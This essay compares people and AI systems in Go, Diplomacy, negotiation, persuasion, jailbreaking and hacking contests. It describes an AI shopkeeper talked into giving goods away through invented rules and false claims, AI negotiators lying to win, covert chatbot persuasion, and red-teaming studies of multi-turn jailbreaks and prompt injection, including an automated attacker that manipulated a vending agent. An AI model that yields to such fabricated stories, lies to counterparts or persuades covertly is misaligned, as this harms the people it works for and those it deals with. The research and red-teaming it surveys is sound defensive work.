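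KataGo opened the third game, on 21 July, on a different corner point. Shin knew a reply that had worked very well for him in practice, but after two minutes and 25 seconds he chose another first move because he wanted to take the game in a new direction, as he explained in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*. He then built territory and avoided large fights. Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* reports that the commentator Park Jung-sang, a leading professional, was struck by an exchange in the upper right where Shin knowingly accepted a small loss to keep the position simple. Shin's estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%, and he won by 11.5 points.

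Shin showed good judgement in accepting the loss that Park admired. He knew which positions he could handle and gave up a few points to reach them. KataGo would have rated another move higher, but its estimate doesn't account for how likely a person is to make a mistake afterwards.

### Why the result surprised people

The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many Go experts would have called one win a success, and that some analysts thought a human might need as many as six handicap stones. Other professionals had lost to KataGo with three stones and sometimes four. Lantz's *Go lives* reports that Tencent's FineArt wins about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals.

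Those FineArt games are casual, however, with one minute a move, and Lantz's account suggests nobody had played a serious match for much money before Shin. Shin had five hours, months of study and a bonus of 50 million won (about $34,000) for each win. Time also makes a large difference in the chess odds games. Park also thought that without ten years of training with AI, people would have struggled even with three stones.

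KataGo was also a more forgiving opponent than Leela's odds programs. Its training includes some handicap games, but it does not learn which positions people in particular find difficult. Shin noticed that it takes no desperate risks when it is behind. A Go program designed to exploit people might be able to give more stones. The forum discussion *Anyone else looking forward to this?* offers a hint of this. It is about another handicap event, where people lost two games with five stones and then won with four. One member suspected that the program had trained against human games because it played so many trick moves, but also thought the losers had handled their head start poorly.

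Three games are too few to show how many stones the best player needs. Someone with a 30% chance of winning each game would still win at least two of the three about 22% of the time, and Shin would not say he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones. Together with his practice record, the match suggests KataGo's lead over him in a slow, well-prepared game is around two stones and probably less than three. He won by keeping his head start, without using the ring attack that had beaten earlier versions.

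### From the board to real conflict

The 2023 post used chess to make a point about war between people and a rogue AI, but its author accepted that the experiment shows very little about how large an advantage people would need. In chess and Go, the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and neither can bring in material from outside. The post lists secret information, new technology and betrayal among the features of real conflict that favour the more intelligent side. But it also notes that people might begin with far more than an extra queen, including control of the AI's electricity and computers. No handicap on a board represents that kind of leverage well. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* similarly noted that a losing chess player cannot gain by turning over the board, unless that player can also overpower the opponent or the judges.

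The chess results are a reason to be cautious about any estimate of a safe head start. In 2023, an extra queen was enough for an amateur rated about 1,100 to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, nine times in ten. By the end of 2024, LeelaQueenOdds, a program trained to play human opponents with this handicap, was performing at a rating between 2,000 and 2,700, depending on the time limit. The earlier test had therefore mostly measured how poorly Stockfish suited the task.

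People's best method on the board, exchanging material and keeping the position simple, may also work less well elsewhere because it relies on the other side's losses being close to permanent. An exchange would do less harm to an opponent that could replace its lost pieces or recruit some of yours.

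## 2022 to 2026: negotiation, persuasion and deception

Many contests, unlike chess, are won by getting the other side to believe or concede something, as when a buyer claims to have seen a lower price elsewhere. People practise this all their lives, and much of the skill is tacit. A good negotiator can often sense that the other side is near its limit without knowing how. If tacit knowledge gives people a lasting advantage over machines, that advantage should appear in these contests.

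### Whether Cicero won by talking

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power just before the First World War and fight over "supply centres", the regions that decide who wins. The players negotiate before each turn, then submit their moves at the same time. They need allies to make progress, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary English. One part chooses moves, and a language model writes messages to fit them. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked whether Cicero won through negotiation or through better moves.

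In the first experiment, seven copies of Cicero played each other in 180 games, and only three of the copies could send messages. Those three gained about 0.2 supply centres when they exchanged real messages about moves instead of random ones from old games, a difference that could easily be chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

Two to four people then played in each of 24 games, with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of the games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally strong.

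To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to record their planned moves before they started talking. The researchers counted a suggestion as successful if the other player made the suggested move without having planned it. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's suggestions to people. But Cicero was also hard to persuade, and people's suggestions to it succeeded 8.6% of the time.

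People also seemed to break more promises than Cicero did, although only about half of the broken promises that the detection software flagged were real. People were poor at spotting lies. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of other people's of being lies, but caught only 5 of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another.

People were therefore better at persuading other people, but Cicero's better moves outweighed this advantage. The short turns may also have hurt human players, who had ten minutes a turn to negotiate with up to six others. A person sent about 107 messages a game, while each copy of Cicero sent about 205.

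### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

People had much more success talking a language model out of money. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a version of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers. Over about a month, it lost money by selling below cost and giving discounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Staff particularly enjoyed talking it into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss.

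Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and changes to the shop. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

Anthropic also added an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and missed many of the same problems, so its second opinion added little.

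Customers found other tricks. An engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When staff voted on a name for the manager, one person claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted the same way. Claudius believed it, then mistook the vote on a name for a vote on who should have the job and announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive.

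From mid-November 2025, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested Claudius in their newsroom for three weeks, and its vending business went bankrupt, according to the *Journal's* account, which To Vima republished. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) quotes a passage describing how the *Journal's* director of data journalism cited an obviously fake company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and Claudius cut every price to zero. Ben's Bites' *In an experiment, Claude ran a vending machine in the WSJ newsroom* reports a loss of more than $1,000 and mentions a free PlayStation. The reporters tried the set-ups from both phases, so the total doesn't show how much the later changes helped.

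These results fit the definition of a human advantage fairly well. Two separate groups beat the shopkeeper repeatedly, using many different stories and no special training. But little money was at stake, and Anthropic had not trained the model to run a shop or given it new defences against manipulation.

### Why a helpful model gives way

Developers train assistants such as Claude to help the person they are talking to. That person's account of the situation is usually the best information available, so it makes sense for the model to accept it. But a shop's customers gain from a lower price and may say whatever gets them one. Anthropic suspects that this training caused many of the problems by leading the models to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

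Claudius also had few ways to check a story. If a customer told a human cashier about a new rule that all snacks must be free, the cashier would find it odd to hear this from a customer and would ask the manager. Asking Cash would have helped Claudius less, because Cash tended to believe the same stories. People use similar stories to get models to provide help that their safeguards forbid.

If the weakness comes from training, more training should reduce it. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a fairly small model trained to bargain as a buyer, with rewards based on the deals it made. When it reached a deal, it kept about 84% of the available gain on average, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 kept 44%. This suggests that developers can train models to bargain less softly, but the sellers were also AI models, so the experiment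 doesn't show whether the trained buyer would resist a person who invented a story.

### Bargaining against business students

Early comparisons had made AI negotiators look weak. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested small models on a sale in which the seller would accept as little as $225,000. People settled around $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. Two models drifted to $225,000 whether they were buying or selling. Models acting as sellers often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions.

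Stronger models negotiate better. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students negotiated against OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a university negotiation course, with incentives that included course credit and a cash lottery. Zhu and colleagues measured how the two sides split the "pie", the total gain from a deal compared with walking away. Suppose the seller of a building has another offer of $400,000, and the buyer could get an equally good building for $500,000. The pie is $100,000, and a price of $450,000 splits it equally.

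In an exercise of this kind, over price alone, GPT-5 played the buyer and took an average of 60.3% of the pie over 68 sessions. In the example, that would mean a price of $439,700. In a second exercise, students and GPT-5 negotiated several terms of a job offer at once. The students took 53.8% over 40 sessions, a lead small enough that it could be due to chance. They had just taken lessons on this type of negotiation, while GPT-5 had extra software to track the other side's interests and plan its tactics.

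Negotiations over several terms also reward finding trades that benefit both sides. In a similar job negotiation exercise, pairs of students achieved 87% of the largest possible joint gain, while pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%.

Other experiments give people no clear lead either. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) summarises a study by Chen and Huang in which people acting as retailers bargained with AI suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people. The AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange structured offers but not converse freely.

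Fu and colleagues' own experiment was about fairness. Participants in Japan divided 100 points, worth 40 yen each, with another person or with an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT. The first player made an offer, the second could reject it and make a counter-offer, and the first could then make a final offer. Each delay cut the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%.

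Two players who cared only about money could work out the best opening offer by reasoning backwards from the last one. In the last offer, the first player could keep all 100 points, which would be worth 36 to them after two delays. The second player's counter-offer would therefore have to give the first player 60 points, which would also be worth 36 after one delay. That would leave the second player 40 points, worth 16 to them after the same delay. So the first player should open by offering 16 points and keeping 84.

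People often depart from such predictions, partly because they care about fairness. Fu and colleagues found that people offered less to an AI agent than to another person. People also became more willing to accept unfair offers from the AI when its earnings could benefit another participant. Caring less about fairness to a machine may help people bargain harder, but they gain from a low offer only if the machine accepts it.

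### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of human and AI persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were leading models instructed to give information. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

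| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their results did not clearly improve. Their deficit against the AI in the same round of testing fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. None of the 275 people in these first two rounds outperformed the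 AI's average.

Tacit skill with people did not make the human persuaders as persuasive as the AI systems. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, the kind of practice that builds such skill. In most conversations, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But the participants were strangers who could not see or hear each other. Someone the listener already knows and trusts might do better, as might a canvasser speaking in person.

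Speed seems to explain much of the AI's lead. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The test interface probably widened the speed gap a little, because it stopped people from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

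The total number of claims a persuader made predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

In a final experiment, the AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21p per person and the canvassers an extra 7p.

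Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

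### Covert persuasion and the choice not to talk

Participants in these studies agreed to a long conversation, which people outside a study can refuse. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could avoid such refusals by hiding its purpose. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

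A single open conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points, compared with the equivalent of 1 point for eight weeks of covert persuasion. This suggests that a concentrated argument matters more than secrecy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation.

Campaigns have the same trouble getting people to talk. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News) reports that one political firm sent over 3 million text messages before the November 2026 US elections and got just over 35,000 conversations, about one for every 86 messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's success in studies has not carried over to the real world. But ordinary campaign methods are also weak. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language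 Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Ignoring an AI's messages seems to protect people from persuasion better than debating it does. Ignoring a message takes no skill in argument, and it gives people leverage because the AI needs their attention to persuade them.

### Reputation and memory of past dealings

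People and AI systems exploit much the same weakness in each other, a tendency to accept claims without checking them. People invent a few facts tailored to a particular model's sycophancy, while AI systems make more claims than a person has time to check. Both methods work best when the target has no information about the other side's record or motives.

In the Diplomacy games, people reported lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that Cicero would not hold a grudge. Claudius's customers also had little reason to fear consequences.

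Memory could change this. Suppose a false story gets a customer a $20 discount, and each ordinary purchase is worth $3 to that customer. If the shop bans anyone it catches lying, a banned customer loses $3 for each further purchase they would have made. Leaving aside any legal penalty, a lie that the shop is sure to discover therefore pays only if the customer would have made six or fewer. The customer records that Anthropic added in the second phase could support such a rule, but they would help only if Claudius found out that a story was false, which it often didn't try to do.

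AI systems, too, can benefit from lying in one-off deals. Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate with each other, with no later deals in which a good reputation could have helped. Models that lied more than their opponent tended to get a slightly larger share. Models with a better reputation score, which another AI assigned after reading the conversation, tended to get less. One model lied in 6% of negotiations over several terms and 47% of those over price alone, where there was little to discuss except claims that the other side couldn't check.

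An AI negotiator may start at a disadvantage because people see it as an AI, regardless of how well it bargains. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain for money in groups of three, where any two could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but some were labelled on screen as AI. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. The gap did not clearly change over ten rounds with the same partners, and it was about as large when the instructions said that the AI was acting for a person.

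People can also protect themselves by learning what an AI is trying to do. In an experiment on 60 British political issues, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that labeling the chatbot as AI made little difference. Telling people beforehand that it was trying to persuade them, and showing them its instructions, reduced the chatbot's influence on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. The warning gave people some of what they would normally learn from past dealings with a salesperson, but it required someone willing to disclose the instructions.

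## 2023 to 2026: people against the safeguards of language models

Anthropic had given Claudius, its AI shopkeeper, no special defences against customers who made up stories. Developers work much harder to stop their models from helping people build weapons or break into computers. Their safeguards include training a model to refuse and running separate programs that screen its inputs and answers. Red-teamers test these safeguards by trying to get past them with jailbreaks, which make a model give help its developer forbids, and prompt injections, which plant instructions in something the model reads, such as an email.

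Testers usually measure the attack success rate, but they calculate it in different ways. An attacker who fails 99 times and then succeeds has a rate of 1% if every attempt counts, and 100% if one success is enough. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) proposes that testers define what they are estimating and for what kind of attacker.

Earlier research suggested that automated attackers would easily outdo people, because simple algorithms fooled image-recognition programs far more reliably than any person could. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues explained in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that language models were harder to attack this way. A small change in wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably, so an algorithm has little guidance about what to change next. One well-known method uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, a total of 256,000, to produce a single short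 attack.

### Conversations against single messages

In 2024, people were much better than the automated methods of the time at getting past safeguards. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red-teamers try 240 harmful requests against four defences, all built on the same small Llama model. Up to three people tried each request separately, for at most 30 minutes each. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences for which the reported success rates of automated attacks were in single digits. The developers of one defence had reported no successful attacks, but people got past it on 70.4% of the requests. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

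Li and colleagues also ran six automated methods against three of the defences, and counted the automated attack on a request as successful if any of the six worked. People's success rate was still 20 to 65 percentage points higher. But people could hold a conversation with the model, and 92% of their successful attacks took more than one turn, while the automated methods had to succeed with one message. Li and colleagues advised caution in comparing the two.

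Later tests by the technology company Cisco suggest that the extra turns could account for part of the human lead. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a success rate in the low single digits with one message and nearly 25% over several. However, three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message ones. Across all 15 models, the multi-turn success rate ranged from about 8% to 88%.

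In a separate test, Li and colleagues asked the red-teamers to recover biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. The red-teamers spent 240 hours on 43 questions and beat the six automated methods combined by 26 points. They succeeded less often than on the ordinary requests, perhaps because none of them had technical experience in biosecurity.

### A crowd against one program

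Nasr and colleagues tested automated attacks against 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated methods that used little computing power and were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their methods to each defence and used more computing power, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

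More than 500 people attempted 40 challenges in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge was to make an AI agent do something its user had not asked for. Participants beat every challenge, although on some fewer than one submission in 200 worked.

An automated search program attempted 29 of the same scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. It succeeded in about 20 of them (69%), while at least one person succeeded in each of the 29.

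This comparison favours people because it compares many people with one run of one program. If 50 people each had an independent 10% chance of beating a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9^50). Extra attempts would also help the program. If each run had a 69% chance in every scenario, at least one of four independent runs would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.31^4). The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs and expected several runs to help significantly.

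Individual results were much closer to the program's. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. They also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. The competition shows that a large group of people can find weaknesses that one automated search misses, but it is weak evidence that a typical skilled person is better than the program.

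### Why people did well with little feedback

Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions and see whether an attack worked, but they did not know which defence they faced, if any. People can learn a lot from one failed attack, because they can guess why the model refused and try an unrelated attack next.

A program that learns only whether an attack worked cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so Nasr and colleagues had a second language model score each of the search program's attempts from 1 to 10. But scores can mislead. Another of their automated attackers learned to raise its score in ways that had little to do with how good the defence was, and a person checking the results could see this.

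Nasr and colleagues credit people's success to creativity and knowledge of the subject. They looked only briefly at the search program's attacks and saw no completely new strategy. This fits the explanation that people's advantage comes from judgement about what to try, although quick feedback on each attempt should reduce that advantage.

People also had the advantage of moving second. A developer has to settle on a defence before seeing the attacks, and attackers can then study it for as long as it stays the same, as Dota players did with OpenAI Five. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak they know about, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report what they find.

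### From minutes to hours

Red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, have had to work longer as safeguards improved. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The red-teamers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests, in this case about biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert broke the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

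The institute nevertheless broke every system it tested, and most of the improvement was in a few well-defended areas. One model took five hours to break for biological requests and ten minutes for another kind. Models whose weights anyone can download took about 20 minutes, because the attacker can switch off some of the safeguards.

Making models more capable did not make them much safer. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks from a public competition. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who leads the institute's red team, attributes the progress to investment in engineering.

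In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated method had succeeded against a defence that people had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking, with only one full success. The method took months to develop and then cost about $330 to run.

The institute's staff now combine their own ideas with automated tools, much as the amateurs who won the first freestyle chess tournament combined theirs with engines. The team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 *New York Times* report carried by *The Indian Express*.

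### An attacker trained by self-play

In July 2026 OpenAI described an automated attacker that did better than human red-teamers. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it through a form of self-play, rewarding the attacker when an attack worked and the defending models when they resisted and finished their original task. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks, so the team trained it against many defenders, much as DeepMind had trained AlphaStar in a league. The training used about as much computing power as the equivalent stage of OpenAI's main models.

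Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker and only one attempt, did about as well as the human contestants. GPT-Red, which could test attacks on the defender before submitting one, succeeded in far more scenarios than the contestants had. Wallace and colleagues add that this does not make GPT-Red better than people everywhere, because people may find kinds of attack that it has not.

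GPT-Red also manipulated an AI shopkeeper, as customers had done with Claudius. Andon Labs had set up a similar agent to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel someone else's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model less than 4% of the time. The human attacks from the competition also failed, but they are a weak test because the competitors wrote them for older models and had no chance to adapt them. Nasr and colleagues found the same fault in earlier tests of defences.

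The people who design a benchmark decide in advance which harms, attacks and settings count, and so what an automated attacker looks for. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) accepts that automated attackers find more weaknesses than people on several standard benchmarks, and do so faster and more cheaply. But it compares the problem of fixed benchmarks to that of medical trials that left out women. The results of those trials could be sound for the people tested and still miss harm to others. A higher score on the same test is no evidence that a machine has the judgement to notice what the test left out.

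Human attackers also supply material for automated tests. The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) draws on a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers, along with automated attacks, for its public benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the prompt injection results for December 2026. Testers compromised the best model within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and the worst 94.3% of the time.

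### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026 the nonprofit research group FAR.AI tested four leading models with the same attacks. Its researchers included Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo with the ring attack. Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

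| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert's experience helped greatly against the two weaker models. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, 46% were, compared with 1.8%. But the expert did best in the same areas as random search, so Timm and colleagues concluded that experience had made attacks on known weak points more effective and had not uncovered different ones. The rules left the expert little room to find others, since they required the same building blocks as the random search and an even spread of attacks across 23 basic types.

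No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the expert's experience made no difference with those models. The $14,000 is a lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists. Even if 3 in every 1,000 random attacks were universal, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time.

The test also left out attacks that change in response to a model's answers, because running them on this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. People had relied on them in Nasr and colleagues' competition. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The results show that an expert can no longer break the two strongest models just by recombining known methods, but not how long those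 models would withstand an attacker who can adapt.

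## 2025 to 2026: people and AI agents in hacking competitions

Unlike red-teamers, who attack AI models, most hackers attack ordinary software. AI agents now compete with them at this too. The usual contest is capture the flag (CTF), in which teams break into specially built programs to recover hidden strings of text called flags. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes puzzle-style CTFs, in which teams solve separate challenges for points, from attack-and-defence CTFs, in which each team attacks the others' running services while protecting its own.

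Most puzzles fall into a few standard categories. A cryptography challenge might use a cipher badly, so that a team can recover the secret. In reverse engineering, teams get a program without its source code and work out what it does. In forensics challenges, they look for evidence hidden in files or recorded network traffic, and in web challenges, they break into a website.

### Why these puzzles suit machines

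Some contests give each challenge a fixed value. Others use dynamic scoring, in which a challenge loses value as more teams solve it. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest whose hardest challenges are worth up to ten times as much as its easiest. At that ratio, a team that solves two of the hardest challenges earns as much as one that solves 20 of the easiest. An agent that solves most of the challenges can therefore finish behind people who solve the few it cannot.

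A team finds out whether a flag is right as soon as it submits one, so an agent does not need judgement to determine when it has finished. Each challenge is small and separate from the others, so a team can run one agent on each, or several on the same one. As with attacks on safeguards, extra attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Include Security adds that mistakes have minor consequences and that players have published many solutions to earlier challenges, which models can learn from.

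Hacking competitions provide many examples and quick feedback, so a human lead based on tacit knowledge or judgement should not last long. People and agents also work on the same puzzles without playing against each other, so neither gains by studying the other's weaknesses.

### Fast starts in 2025

In March 2025, Palisade Research and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells training, held a 48-hour contest between people and AI agents. It had 20 challenges, mostly in cryptography and reverse engineering, which teams could solve on their own computers. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, reports that four of the seven agents Palisade evaluated each solved 19 of the 20.

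Anthropic's model Claude was among the AI entrants that solved 19 challenges, and it finished 30th of 161 teams. Rankings depended partly on speed, and Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher running it was moving house. Anthropic calculated that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. The challenge that every AI team failed also had the lowest solve rate among human teams, at about 14%.

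Agents did worse in Cyber Apocalypse, a larger contest with 62 challenges, many of which required work on other machines. The best agent, CAI, solved 20 challenges and finished 859th, around the top 10% of all teams, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), who built CAI, instead give its highest position during the contest, 22nd of 8,129 teams.

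In April Claude entered the much harder PlaidCTF and solved nothing, as did about 70% of the teams. A week later it also solved nothing in the qualifier for DEF CON, the most prestigious CTF. Claude had solved 95% of the challenges in one contest and none in another three weeks later, which shows how much an agent's result depends on the difficulty of the puzzles.

Claude's progress was equally uneven in a contest that Airbnb held in June. It solved 13 of 30 challenges within an hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

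### NeuroGrid

In November 2025, Hack The Box ran a bigger comparison called NeuroGrid between human-only teams and AI-assisted teams, in which people supervised AI agents. Both groups had 72 hours to work on the same 36 challenges, which covered nine areas of security at four levels of difficulty. These figures come from Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* and Pogorelec's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026).

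| | Human-only teams | AI-assisted teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1,337 | 156 |
| Attempted at least one challenge | 958 | 120 |
| Share of those that solved at least one | 46% | 73% |
| Most challenges solved by one team | 36 | 32 |

Overall, AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Part of that lead came from the many human-only teams that solved nothing, which made up more than half of the 958. If the solve rate means the average share of challenges that a team solved, counting only teams that solved at least one (46% of human-only teams and 73% of AI-assisted teams) reduces the lead to 3.2 × 46% / 73%, or about 2.0 times.

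Among the top 5% of teams, AI-assisted teams solved an average of 1.69 times as many challenges as human-only teams. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each field, this compares about 48 human-only teams with six AI-assisted ones. No AI-assisted team solved more than 32 challenges, so those 48 human-only teams averaged at most about 19 (32 / 1.69), and the human team that solved all 36 was exceptional even among strong teams.

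The ratios are hard to interpret because teams chose which field to enter. People who could set up an agent for the contest in 2025 may have been more skilled or committed than the average human-only entrant, in which case the ratios overstate how much the agents helped. But some of the best hackers may have preferred to compete without AI, which would have the opposite effect.

The best evidence of a human advantage is that the winning human team solved every challenge, including three that none of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved. The AI-assisted teams' lead was largest on challenges of medium difficulty and shrank on the hardest ones. The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times as fast as the best human-only teams.

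Hack The Box concluded that employers should keep training senior staff for the hardest problems, but it sells that kind of training, so its advice deserves less weight than the counts it reports. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also have a product to promote, CAI. They list it as first at NeuroGrid, where it won $50,000 with 41 of 45 flags, but this can only mean first among the AI entries.

### An agent among university teams

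A few months later, researchers at IBM and William & Mary, a university in Virginia, tested agents that worked without supervision. Their paper, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), describes a 24-hour CTF on campus with 95 participants. The 17 challenges were new, so models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Each challenge was worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points, for a total of 7,700.

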